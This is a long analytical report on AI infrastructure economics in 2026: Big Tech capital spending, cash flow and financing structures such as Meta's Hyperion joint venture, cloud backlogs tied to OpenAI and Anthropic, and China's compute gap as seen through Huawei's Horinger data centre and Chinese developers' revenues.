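| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In July, Microsoft still planned to spend $175 billion. It has since cut $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut doesn't suggest weaker demand. Amazon's plan looks too low. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the total for all four shows that Amazon had spent more than $170 billion by the end of September. That leaves less than $50 billion for the fourth quarter, so Amazon will have to slow its spending sharply or exceed its plan.

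None of the companies gave a spending figure for 2027 in these results, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase.

### Chips, buildings and warehouses

About 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went to data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期*, by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors, whereas a year earlier the share was half. Epoch AI's standard data centre falls between the two, with 68 per cent of its cost in servers and networking.

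When servers make up a larger share of spending, a company may be filling buildings it put up earlier, or servers may cost more. Microsoft's figure includes higher prices for memory and storage, which raise spending without adding computing power.

Of the four companies, Amazon's total includes the most spending unrelated to AI. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65 per cent. The rest went on things such as warehouses and delivery. The $220 billion plan also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

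Even the AWS figure covers more than AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 570,000 in a quarter. If all of them were Nvidia GB200s, they would need about a gigawatt of IT power and, with their buildings, cost $38 billion at Epoch AI's standard price. Many are Amazon's own Trainium chips, which are far cheaper. So at least $13 billion of the quarter's AWS spending probably went to ordinary servers, storage and buildings that don't yet hold any chips.

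### Spending and operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations before capital expenditure (capex), and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The four companies' cash flows differ a good deal.

Google's operating cash flow was $42.3 billion in the third quarter and its capex was $51.4 billion, which left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Alphabet is Google's parent company). It was the second negative quarter in a row. Most of the shortfall came from two unusual items, a European fine of $5.2 billion and $3.2 billion put into inventory, largely AI systems for sale. Google's plan implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stays at this year's average of $42 billion a quarter, that would leave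 a gap of $21 billion to $31 billion.

Amazon is further into deficit. Its operating cash flow rose 29 per cent to $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). It therefore had about $1.25 of capital spending for every dollar of operating cash flow.

Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Adding back capex gives operating cash flow of about $33 billion. Meta's plan for the year leaves $49 billion to $59 billion of capex for the fourth quarter. Meta expects fourth-quarter revenue to be $8 billion to $11 billion higher than in the third. Even if all of that increase became operating cash flow, capex would still exceed operating cash flow by at least $5 billion.

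Microsoft still has positive free cash flow, and in July it said it expected this to continue through the fiscal year ending in June 2027 (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Its capex has grown much more slowly than the other companies'. But its cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than the 30 per cent in the table, because payments lagged deliveries and it leased less of its equipment.

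### Epoch AI's projection for the third quarter

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of these four companies and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Capex had been growing by about 70 per cent a year, much faster than cash flow.

Spending kept pace with the projection. The five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected, and were on course for $770 billion in 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Growth of 70 per cent a year from $156.1 billion would give about $204 billion in the third quarter, and the four companies spent more than that even without Oracle.

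The four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate follows from Fitzgerald's figures for their free cash flow over twelve months, which fell from $150.6 billion in June to $62.4 billion in September. The September figure replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so the later quarter must have been $88 billion lower. In the third quarter of 2025, the four had free cash flow of roughly $62 billion, mostly from Google and Microsoft.

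Epoch AI was right about the quarter. About $8 billion of the shortfall came from Google's fine and inventory, but the combined figure would be clearly negative even without them. Including Oracle, whose capex already exceeded its cash flow in 2025, would widen the gap.

Google's operating income still rose 30 per cent in the same quarter, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life. Google spent $51.4 billion but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit, and most of the spending will be charged in later years. A year of spending at the third quarter's rate would add about $25 billion to Google's yearly depreciation, now running at $33 billion, if servers last six years and buildings 25.

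### Borrowing, selling shares and leasing

In the third quarter, Google sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, together four and a half times its negative free cash flow, and it bought back no shares. In June it had announced $84.8 billion of share sales to fund its AI build-out, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Google doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling shares, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

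The others have relied more on debt. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and Amazon $15 billion the next month. Oracle, the weakest borrower of the five, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling bonds and shares.

Interest is a small burden for the largest of these companies. At 5 per cent, Google's new bonds cost about $1.4 billion a year in interest, against operating income of $40.6 billion in a single quarter. Shareholders may lose patience before lenders do. Google's shares fell more than 11 per cent after it published its results, wiping out over $280 billion in market value, although slower growth in search advertising also worried investors.

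A company can also lease a data centre instead of buying one. Some leases, called finance leases, amount to buying the asset in instalments, so they count as capex when they begin. Microsoft includes them in its $45.2 billion of capex. Other leases count as ordinary rent and are left out of capex.

Commitments for future years are larger than anything in the current accounts. At the end of September, Google had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The purchases include chips, servers, electricity and some unrelated items such as video rights. Google had also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, the kind of support it gives Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner.

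Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete expects the four companies to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate (Saxena 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The $1.8 trillion estimate is probably too low, because the four would have spent at least $1.44 trillion of it by the end of 2027 if they just repeated their 2026 spending that year.

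### Google's TPUs and who uses them

Google, the largest owner of AI compute, relies mostly on its own TPUs. If chips take three months to go into service, it had about 4 million H100-equivalents (H100e) running at the end of 2025. Google says half of its compute goes to its cloud business, which would be 2 million. If Google DeepMind used 1.6 million, Epoch AI's central estimate, only about 400,000 would be left for search, video and advertising, which seems low for products with billions of users. The categories may overlap, since the cloud business runs Gemini for companies, or DeepMind may have used less than the central estimate, whose 90 per cent interval goes down to 1 million.

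Google's own researchers and products can't use the TPUs it rents to customers such as Anthropic, which matters because the company is short of capacity. In July it warned that it was adding capacity from other clouds at a higher cost than its own, according to S&P Global (2026), and its contract with SpaceX began in October.

Google also sells complete TPU systems to outside customers, and these sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud business's growth in the third quarter. A sale brings in money sooner than a rental, and the buyer has to find the building and the power. Google counts the systems as inventory until it delivers them, so their cost is not part of the $51.4 billion of capex. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 per TPUv7, the increase would be at most 900,000 chips, and probably far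 fewer, because each system contains a lot of other equipment.

### Cloud revenue and backlogs

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out much of what they build. All three report a backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but not yet received services for. The table sets the backlogs beside the contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed:

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
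| Cloud revenue, third quarter | $46.0 billion (AWS) | $33.2 billion (Azure) | $30.7 billion |
| Growth in a year | 39% | 48% | more than 100% |
| Backlog | $578 billion | $677 billion | $568 billion |
| OpenAI's contracts | $138 billion | $250 billion | not published |
| Anthropic's minimum payments | $110 billion | $45 billion | $121 billion |
| The two as a share of backlog | up to 43% | up to 44% | at least 21%, if all counted |

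Amazon's backlog comes from 鲍奕龙's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), Microsoft's from its *FY27 Q1* results, and the Azure revenue from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The shares for Amazon and Microsoft are upper limits, because OpenAI has already used some of the capacity it signed for. Microsoft's backlog also includes office software and other business products.

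OpenAI and Anthropic matter even more to the growth of the backlogs. Microsoft's backlog rose 73 per cent in a year, or about $286 billion. OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment in October 2025, just after that year began, and Anthropic's contract followed in November. Together the two deals slightly exceed the whole increase. Amazon's backlog was $200 billion a year earlier, and the two developers could account for about two-thirds of its rise.

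A backlog is therefore weaker evidence of broad demand than its size suggests. It gives the clouds a claim on future payments, but both developers have to find the money. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so a sum equal to all of it went to one supplier, though some of that was a share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for chips. An analysis of Microsoft's filings found that around 70 per cent of the company's AI business depends entirely on OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

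Current cloud revenue is better evidence, because customers have paid it or owe it for services they have received. AWS grew faster than at any time in nearly five years, and Jassy expects growth of more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Two years at 40 per cent would take its annualised revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, though Amazon didn't give the amount.

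AWS is also very profitable, with operating income of $17.8 billion in the quarter, but that is only about a third of what Amazon invested in it in the same period. For now, part of the money for AWS's growth has to come from the retail business, lenders and Amazon's cash reserves. Jassy said Amazon plans to offer Trainium, the chip in its New Carlisle campus, outside its own data centres in late 2027. That would let customers pay some of the building costs, as Google's TPU buyers do.

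### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft added 24 data centres in the third quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆涵之, 2026). Its largest data centres use a design it calls Fairwater, which it has built near Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. At Epoch AI's standard price, the 636-megawatt Atlanta site would have cost about $24 billion, roughly half of what Microsoft now spends in a quarter.

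Microsoft designed Fairwater so that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips can work on a single job, whereas older cloud data centres run many small, separate ones. It stacked the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between chips, because signals take longer over long cables. Liquid cooling in a closed loop lets each rack draw about 140 kilowatts. In Atlanta, Microsoft judged the grid reliable enough to leave out the backup generators and batteries that usually protect the servers, which saved money and time.

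Microsoft has linked the sites with a dedicated fibre-optic network so that one training run can use several of them. This lets it build where power is available instead of looking for one place with enough power for all the chips. The chips must still exchange results over hundreds of kilometres, so engineers have to arrange the work to make distant sites communicate less often than neighbouring racks.

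The same data halls can serve OpenAI, Microsoft's own models or other Azure customers. If OpenAI used less compute than it has promised to, Microsoft could offer the chips to someone else, although the price would depend on how scarce compute was.

### How advertising uses Meta's chips

Meta has no comparable cloud business, so advertising has to pay for its build-out. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each.

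AI chips do contribute directly to that revenue. Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta's software chooses a few posts and advertisements from an enormous number. A fast model first narrows these to perhaps a few thousand. Larger models then estimate how likely the person is to watch or click on each one, or buy what it advertises. For an advertisement, the software multiplies that probability by the advertiser's bid. If an advertiser offers $20 per purchase and the chance of a purchase is 0.1 per cent, it is in effect bidding 2 cents to appear. If a better model matches the advertisement to a viewer with a 0.11 per cent chance of buying, the same space is worth 2.2 cents.

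Each prediction takes much less computation than a chatbot's answer, but Meta makes thousands of them per visit, and more than 3 billion people visit each day. The models also need a lot of memory, because they store learned values for huge numbers of users, posts and products in tables that can fill terabytes. Meta has to retrain the models constantly as people's interests change.

Meta has recently made its advertising models more like language models. The largest, GEM, trains on thousands of GPUs, and Meta then uses it to train the smaller models that score ads. Meta reported in November 2025 that GEM had raised conversions, such as purchases, by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent in Facebook's main feed. A 4 per cent gain in conversions across all its advertising would be worth about $2.5 billion a quarter if advertisers kept paying the same amount for each one.

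Meta is spending $35 billion a quarter on capital expenditure (capex). Its advertising revenue was about $13 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Even if AI produced all of that increase, the increase would have to last for years to recover one year's capex at the present rate, and longer to cover running costs too.

Much of the new capacity is for Muse, Meta's family of general-purpose models, which has earned little so far. Meta told investors that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to make the models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta's operating margin fell from 40 to 20 per cent in a year (Meta, 2026), mostly because of a legal settlement over teenagers' safety. Without that charge, the margin would have been 35 per cent, according to Gerut's figures. Meta plans to move money from its virtual-reality division to AI and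 to create a new class of shares.

### Prometheus and rented capacity

Meta's largest working site is Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. At Epoch AI's standard price, its 676 megawatts would cost about $26 billion. To open it sooner, Meta put some of the servers in large tent-like structures, which take much less time to build than ordinary data-centre buildings. It also arranged for the pipeline company Williams to build about 400 megawatts of gas-fired generation for the site. Meta owns the chips, so their cost appears in its capex.

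Meta also rents capacity, often from competitors. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, about $3 billion with the neocloud Nebius and reportedly at least $10 billion with Google. Amazon listed Meta first among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter of 2026. Renting lets Meta add compute before its own sites are ready and spread the payments over several years. Most of these payments never count as capex.

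### The Hyperion joint venture

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to develop Hyperion, a much larger campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections. Meta will use the buildings but owns only 20 per cent of the venture, while the funds own 80 per cent.

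Meta contributed the land and the work already under way. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of about $3 billion. Most of the money came from bonds sold to Pimco, a large bond investor, and to others. The bonds pay 6.58 per cent interest and run until 2049.

The $27 billion doesn't include servers. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings and land, it would pay for about 2.25 gigawatts. Filling that space with servers would cost Meta about $58 billion more. The venture therefore finances about a third of the project, and the rest will still be part of Meta's own capex.

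Meta will rent the entire campus under leases that initially run for four years, with options to extend. On their own, such short leases would be a poor basis for 20-year bonds. Repaying $27 billion in equal yearly instalments over 20 years at 6.58 per cent takes about $2.5 billion a year. After four years, Meta would have paid $9.9 billion, mostly interest, and the venture would still owe $24 billion.

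Meta has given a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves the Hyperion campus and it is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. Suppose it left after four years, when the agreed amount was $24 billion, and the campus was worth $15 billion. Meta would owe $9 billion, unless the cap was lower. Because Meta would bear most of the loss, the bondholders are relying largely on its credit, which helps explain why the rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+.

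Meta leaves the venture, including its debt, out of its consolidated accounts because it owns a minority stake and has concluded that it doesn't control the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances. The short leases also reduce the liability Meta has to record. A 20-year lease would have put most of the cost on its balance sheet, but when these leases begin, Meta has to count only the years it is reasonably certain to stay. It adds a payment under the guarantee only if it thinks it will probably have to make one.

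This treatment costs about $270 million a year in extra interest, because the rate on the $27 billion of bonds was roughly a percentage point higher than on Meta's own long-term debt. In return, Meta keeps the right to leave and reports less debt. A fair comparison of its borrowing with that of a company that owns its buildings would add much of the $27 billion back.

Meta has since used the same structure in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent, or $8.2 billion. The other $33 billion is close to what Meta now spends in a quarter. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana. But Epoch AI's schedule puts 3.7 million H100e at Hyperion, the Louisiana site, by the start of 2028. Either Meta will use some of the buildings before the main leases begin, or the schedule is at least a year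 too early.

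## China: Huawei's Horinger data centre and the revenues of Chinese developers

No known AI data centre in China comes close to the largest American ones. In 2022, the United States began cutting China off from the best AI chips and the tools for making them, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese companies increasingly rely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power, mainly from satellite images.

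### How satellite images led to 81,000 H100e

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has few cooling towers, and servers with powerful AI chips produce far more heat than ordinary ones. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. These four have an estimated combined capacity of 286 megawatts of IT power, based on Epoch AI's cooling model.

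They then looked for signs that the buildings were working, such as the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026, and the fourth should open in December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the three buildings' power at 170 megawatts. It assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

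Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs provide nearly all of the estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate's 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

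As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would hold about 11 per cent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site. But the sales figures are uncertain, so this is a weak test.

The study put Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then estimated at about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 per cent. The interval for Horinger corresponds to a share of 2 to 10 per cent.

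| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

The second site also uses 910Cs, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use those chips, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Both Chinese sites get less than half as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2 does.

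Horinger will grow slowly. The fourth building should bring it to 104,000 H100e, and the only other building under construction should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI expects the VNET site to reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would only match Horinger's present computing power.

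### China's share of the world's stock

Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Colossus 2 has 18 times the computing power of Horinger, but of the compute sold since 2022, the United States has only about seven times as much as China. Chinese companies can spread their chips over many smaller sites and rent more chips abroad.

Epoch AI's estimate that about 10 per cent of the compute sold has ended up in China implies roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates. The first, 2.7 million, adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and foreign cloud capacity. The second, 2.8 million, is based on the computing needs of China's AI industry. The second estimate's author already knew the first result and admits to a lot of guesswork, so their close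 agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A total of 2.7 million would be 13 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but only 6 per cent of the stock in autumn 2026.

The sources of China's compute differ in how well outsiders know them:

- **Huawei.** By the end of March 2026 it had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, together they come to about 0.9 million H100e. Analysts' chip counts for 2025 alone differ by a factor of four.
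- **Other Chinese designers.** Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that they get a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from China's main producer in 2026, enough for perhaps 70,000 chips with as much memory as Huawei's. Stockpiled foreign memory could support more.
- **Legal Nvidia sales.** Between bans, Nvidia sold weakened chips such as the H20. Its H20 sales in China fell to zero in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Shipments of the much faster H200 began in August 2026. Nvidia's accounts make these sales easier to estimate than the other foreign sources.
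- **Capacity rented abroad.** *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses known rentals as a lower bound and all the capacity available for rent as an upper bound. Much of the known capacity is in Malaysia. These chips are available to Chinese developers but aren't part of the stock inside China.
- **Smuggled chips.** These are the hardest to count, because the companies involved hide the sales. A count based on reported cases misses whatever nobody has discovered.

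A reasonable central estimate of China's share of the world's compute is 10%, but the true share could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 15%. Huawei's chips make up only about a third of ChinaTalk's total, so Chinese developers probably still do most of their work on foreign chips.

### Why memory limits Huawei more than electricity or money

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Their memory comes from several sources:

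| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

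Manufacturing limits the speed of Huawei's chips more than their number. TSMC made many of the processors in the 910C, but Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck. But without the most advanced machines, SMIC fits only 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

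This second limit will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over a Huawei restricted to Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable memory and the computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times the memory and 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte, which gives it a lead of about 200-fold. By 2028 it has only 11 times the memory but 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, so its lead is still about 100-fold.

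Electricity is much less of a problem for China than chip supply. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy but far behind in semiconductors. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all the Ascend chips made in 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, less than two sites the size of Colossus 2.

Money isn't the first limit either. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs $20,000, and at that price 1.5 million Ascends would cost $30 billion. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Rhodium thinks that finance also limits investment, but it attributes the fall in Tencent's spending in 2025 to a shortage of chips.

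### Whether the gap is closing

Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in hardware. It produced about 530,000 H100e in 2025, 6 per cent of what Nvidia sold. Epoch AI expects it to produce 880,000 in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The gap between their best chips in 4-bit arithmetic is also growing, from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. Weak software makes Huawei's Ascend chips harder to use well. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

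The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. This overstates the actual gap between the two companies' output, which Epoch AI puts at about 25-fold. The gap implied by the Council's claim is closer to the 200-fold gap that would exist if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

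There is stronger evidence that the gap is closing in memory speed. The 950DT reads data from memory about as fast as an H100, and it may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Higher memory bandwidth helps with running agents. Huawei also links more chips to make up for their lower speed, with 384 in its current system against 72 in Nvidia's. However, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output measured by bandwidth would still be only 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, up from 1.4 per cent in 2026.

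By 2030 the increase could be much larger. In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM production capacity grows 18-fold in four years and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Imports could add computing power sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States allows 3 million H200s into China in 2026. These chips would add the equivalent of 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

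Chinese models have kept up with American ones better than Chinese chips have. Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries' models as equal, but Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening" (The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*).

### What Chinese developers earn

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that six leading Chinese companies earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The annualised figures come from 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese account of the study:

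| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| All six | about $11 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | about $105 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover paid access to models. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion in revenue from all its AI-related products in the second quarter, or $7.3 billion annualised. Using that figure instead would raise the six companies' share to about 15 per cent.

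Chinese AI developers' revenue grew from about $4 billion a year in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion a year in August 2026, by the broader count in 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about as quickly, so the Chinese companies aren't catching up.

Epoch AI identifies five sources of income for Chinese developers. The first is consumer apps, which have many users but few paying ones. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. At MiniMax, only 6 per cent of users paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the gross margin on its apps was 4.7 per cent.

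Developers also sell access to their models by the token. Most let anyone download their models, so other companies can sell the same service. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, and within 20 days 26 competitors were offering it on OpenRouter. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens there fell from 88 to 22 per cent. DeepSeek receives about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models, though it earns an estimated gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent on its V4 series.

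Custom systems for companies and government bodies are more profitable than apps but harder to expand, because each one needs its own installation and maintenance. They brought in 74 per cent of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, but only 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026 as the company moved towards standard cloud services.

Licence fees are a newer source of revenue for Chinese developers. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a commercial agreement if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. It is reportedly seeking up to 30 per cent of what American cloud providers earn from the model. It is unclear whether copyright law protects a model's parameters, so such a licence could be hard to enforce.

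The last source of revenue is indirect, and only companies with a cloud or advertising business can earn it. AI increases demand for Alibaba's cloud, and ByteDance sells advertising to the makers of short dramas. About 128,000 short dramas appeared in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 95 per cent of them were made with AI. Only 33,000 appeared in all of 2025.

### Capital spending and how companies finance it

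Rhodium Group expects the 13 companies' spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 and reach $193 billion in 2027. Their expected 2026 spending is about a sixth of American data-centre investment, which Rhodium puts at around $800 billion.

Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. BOFIT put Tencent's spending in the second quarter at 53 billion yuan, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while Rhodium Group puts it at 59 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) in the first half of the year, less than Meta spent in the third quarter alone.

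ByteDance isn't publicly listed, so its spending is harder to track, but Rhodium Group says ByteDance's enlarged plan contributes more to the 2026 increase than any other company's.

In 2025 Chinese companies still looked cautious. Large Chinese cloud providers put 50 per cent of their operating cash flow into capital expenditure, against 71 per cent for American ones, according to UBS figures in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. That changed in the first half of 2026, when the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was −16 billion yuan, down from 170 billion in 2025. Part of the drop came from Tencent paying 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases.

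American companies have covered similar shortfalls mainly with bonds, while Chinese ones use bank loans and share sales. In August Alibaba planned to raise $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to Caixin Global (2026). Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of Rhodium Group's report. Anthropic raised more than twice the four companies' eight-month total in May.

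State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. For chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47 per cent and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14 per cent. Rhodium Group expects any further state support to favour chips over model developers, which leaves the developers more dependent on the stock market. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue in August, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. A fall in share prices could therefore quickly make it harder for Chinese developers to raise money.

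## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment, and who loses if it does not

Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost and lose value quickly, so their owners need to recover the money within a few years. The build-outs differ in who advances that money and who loses it if the income falls short:

| Build-out | Owner of the chips | Who pays first | Income that repays them | Length of contract | Who bears the loss |
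|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (OpenAI) | Oracle | Oracle for chips; Crusoe, its partners and lenders for buildings | OpenAI's fees | Oracle's lease: 15 years; OpenAI's contract: not public | Oracle, then the buildings' owners and lenders |
| TPU lease (Anthropic) | A special purpose vehicle (SPV) | Lenders | Anthropic's rent | 5 years | The SPV's owner and B lenders, and Broadcom up to its limit |
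| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Probably the same SPV | TeraWulf and its lenders | Fluidstack's rent, which Anthropic funds | 10 years | Google, within limits, once the lease begins |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic's cloud payments | Several years | Amazon's shareholders |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft | Payments from OpenAI and other cloud customers | Varies | Microsoft's shareholders |
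| Colossus 1 and 2 | SpaceX, partly through leases | SpaceX's investors and lessor | Rent from Anthropic and Google, sales of Grok | To 2029, but Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Hyperion | Meta | Bondholders and Blue Owl's funds for buildings; Meta for chips | Meta's advertising | 4-year leases; bonds to 2049 | Meta, up to a cap, then the funds and bondholders |
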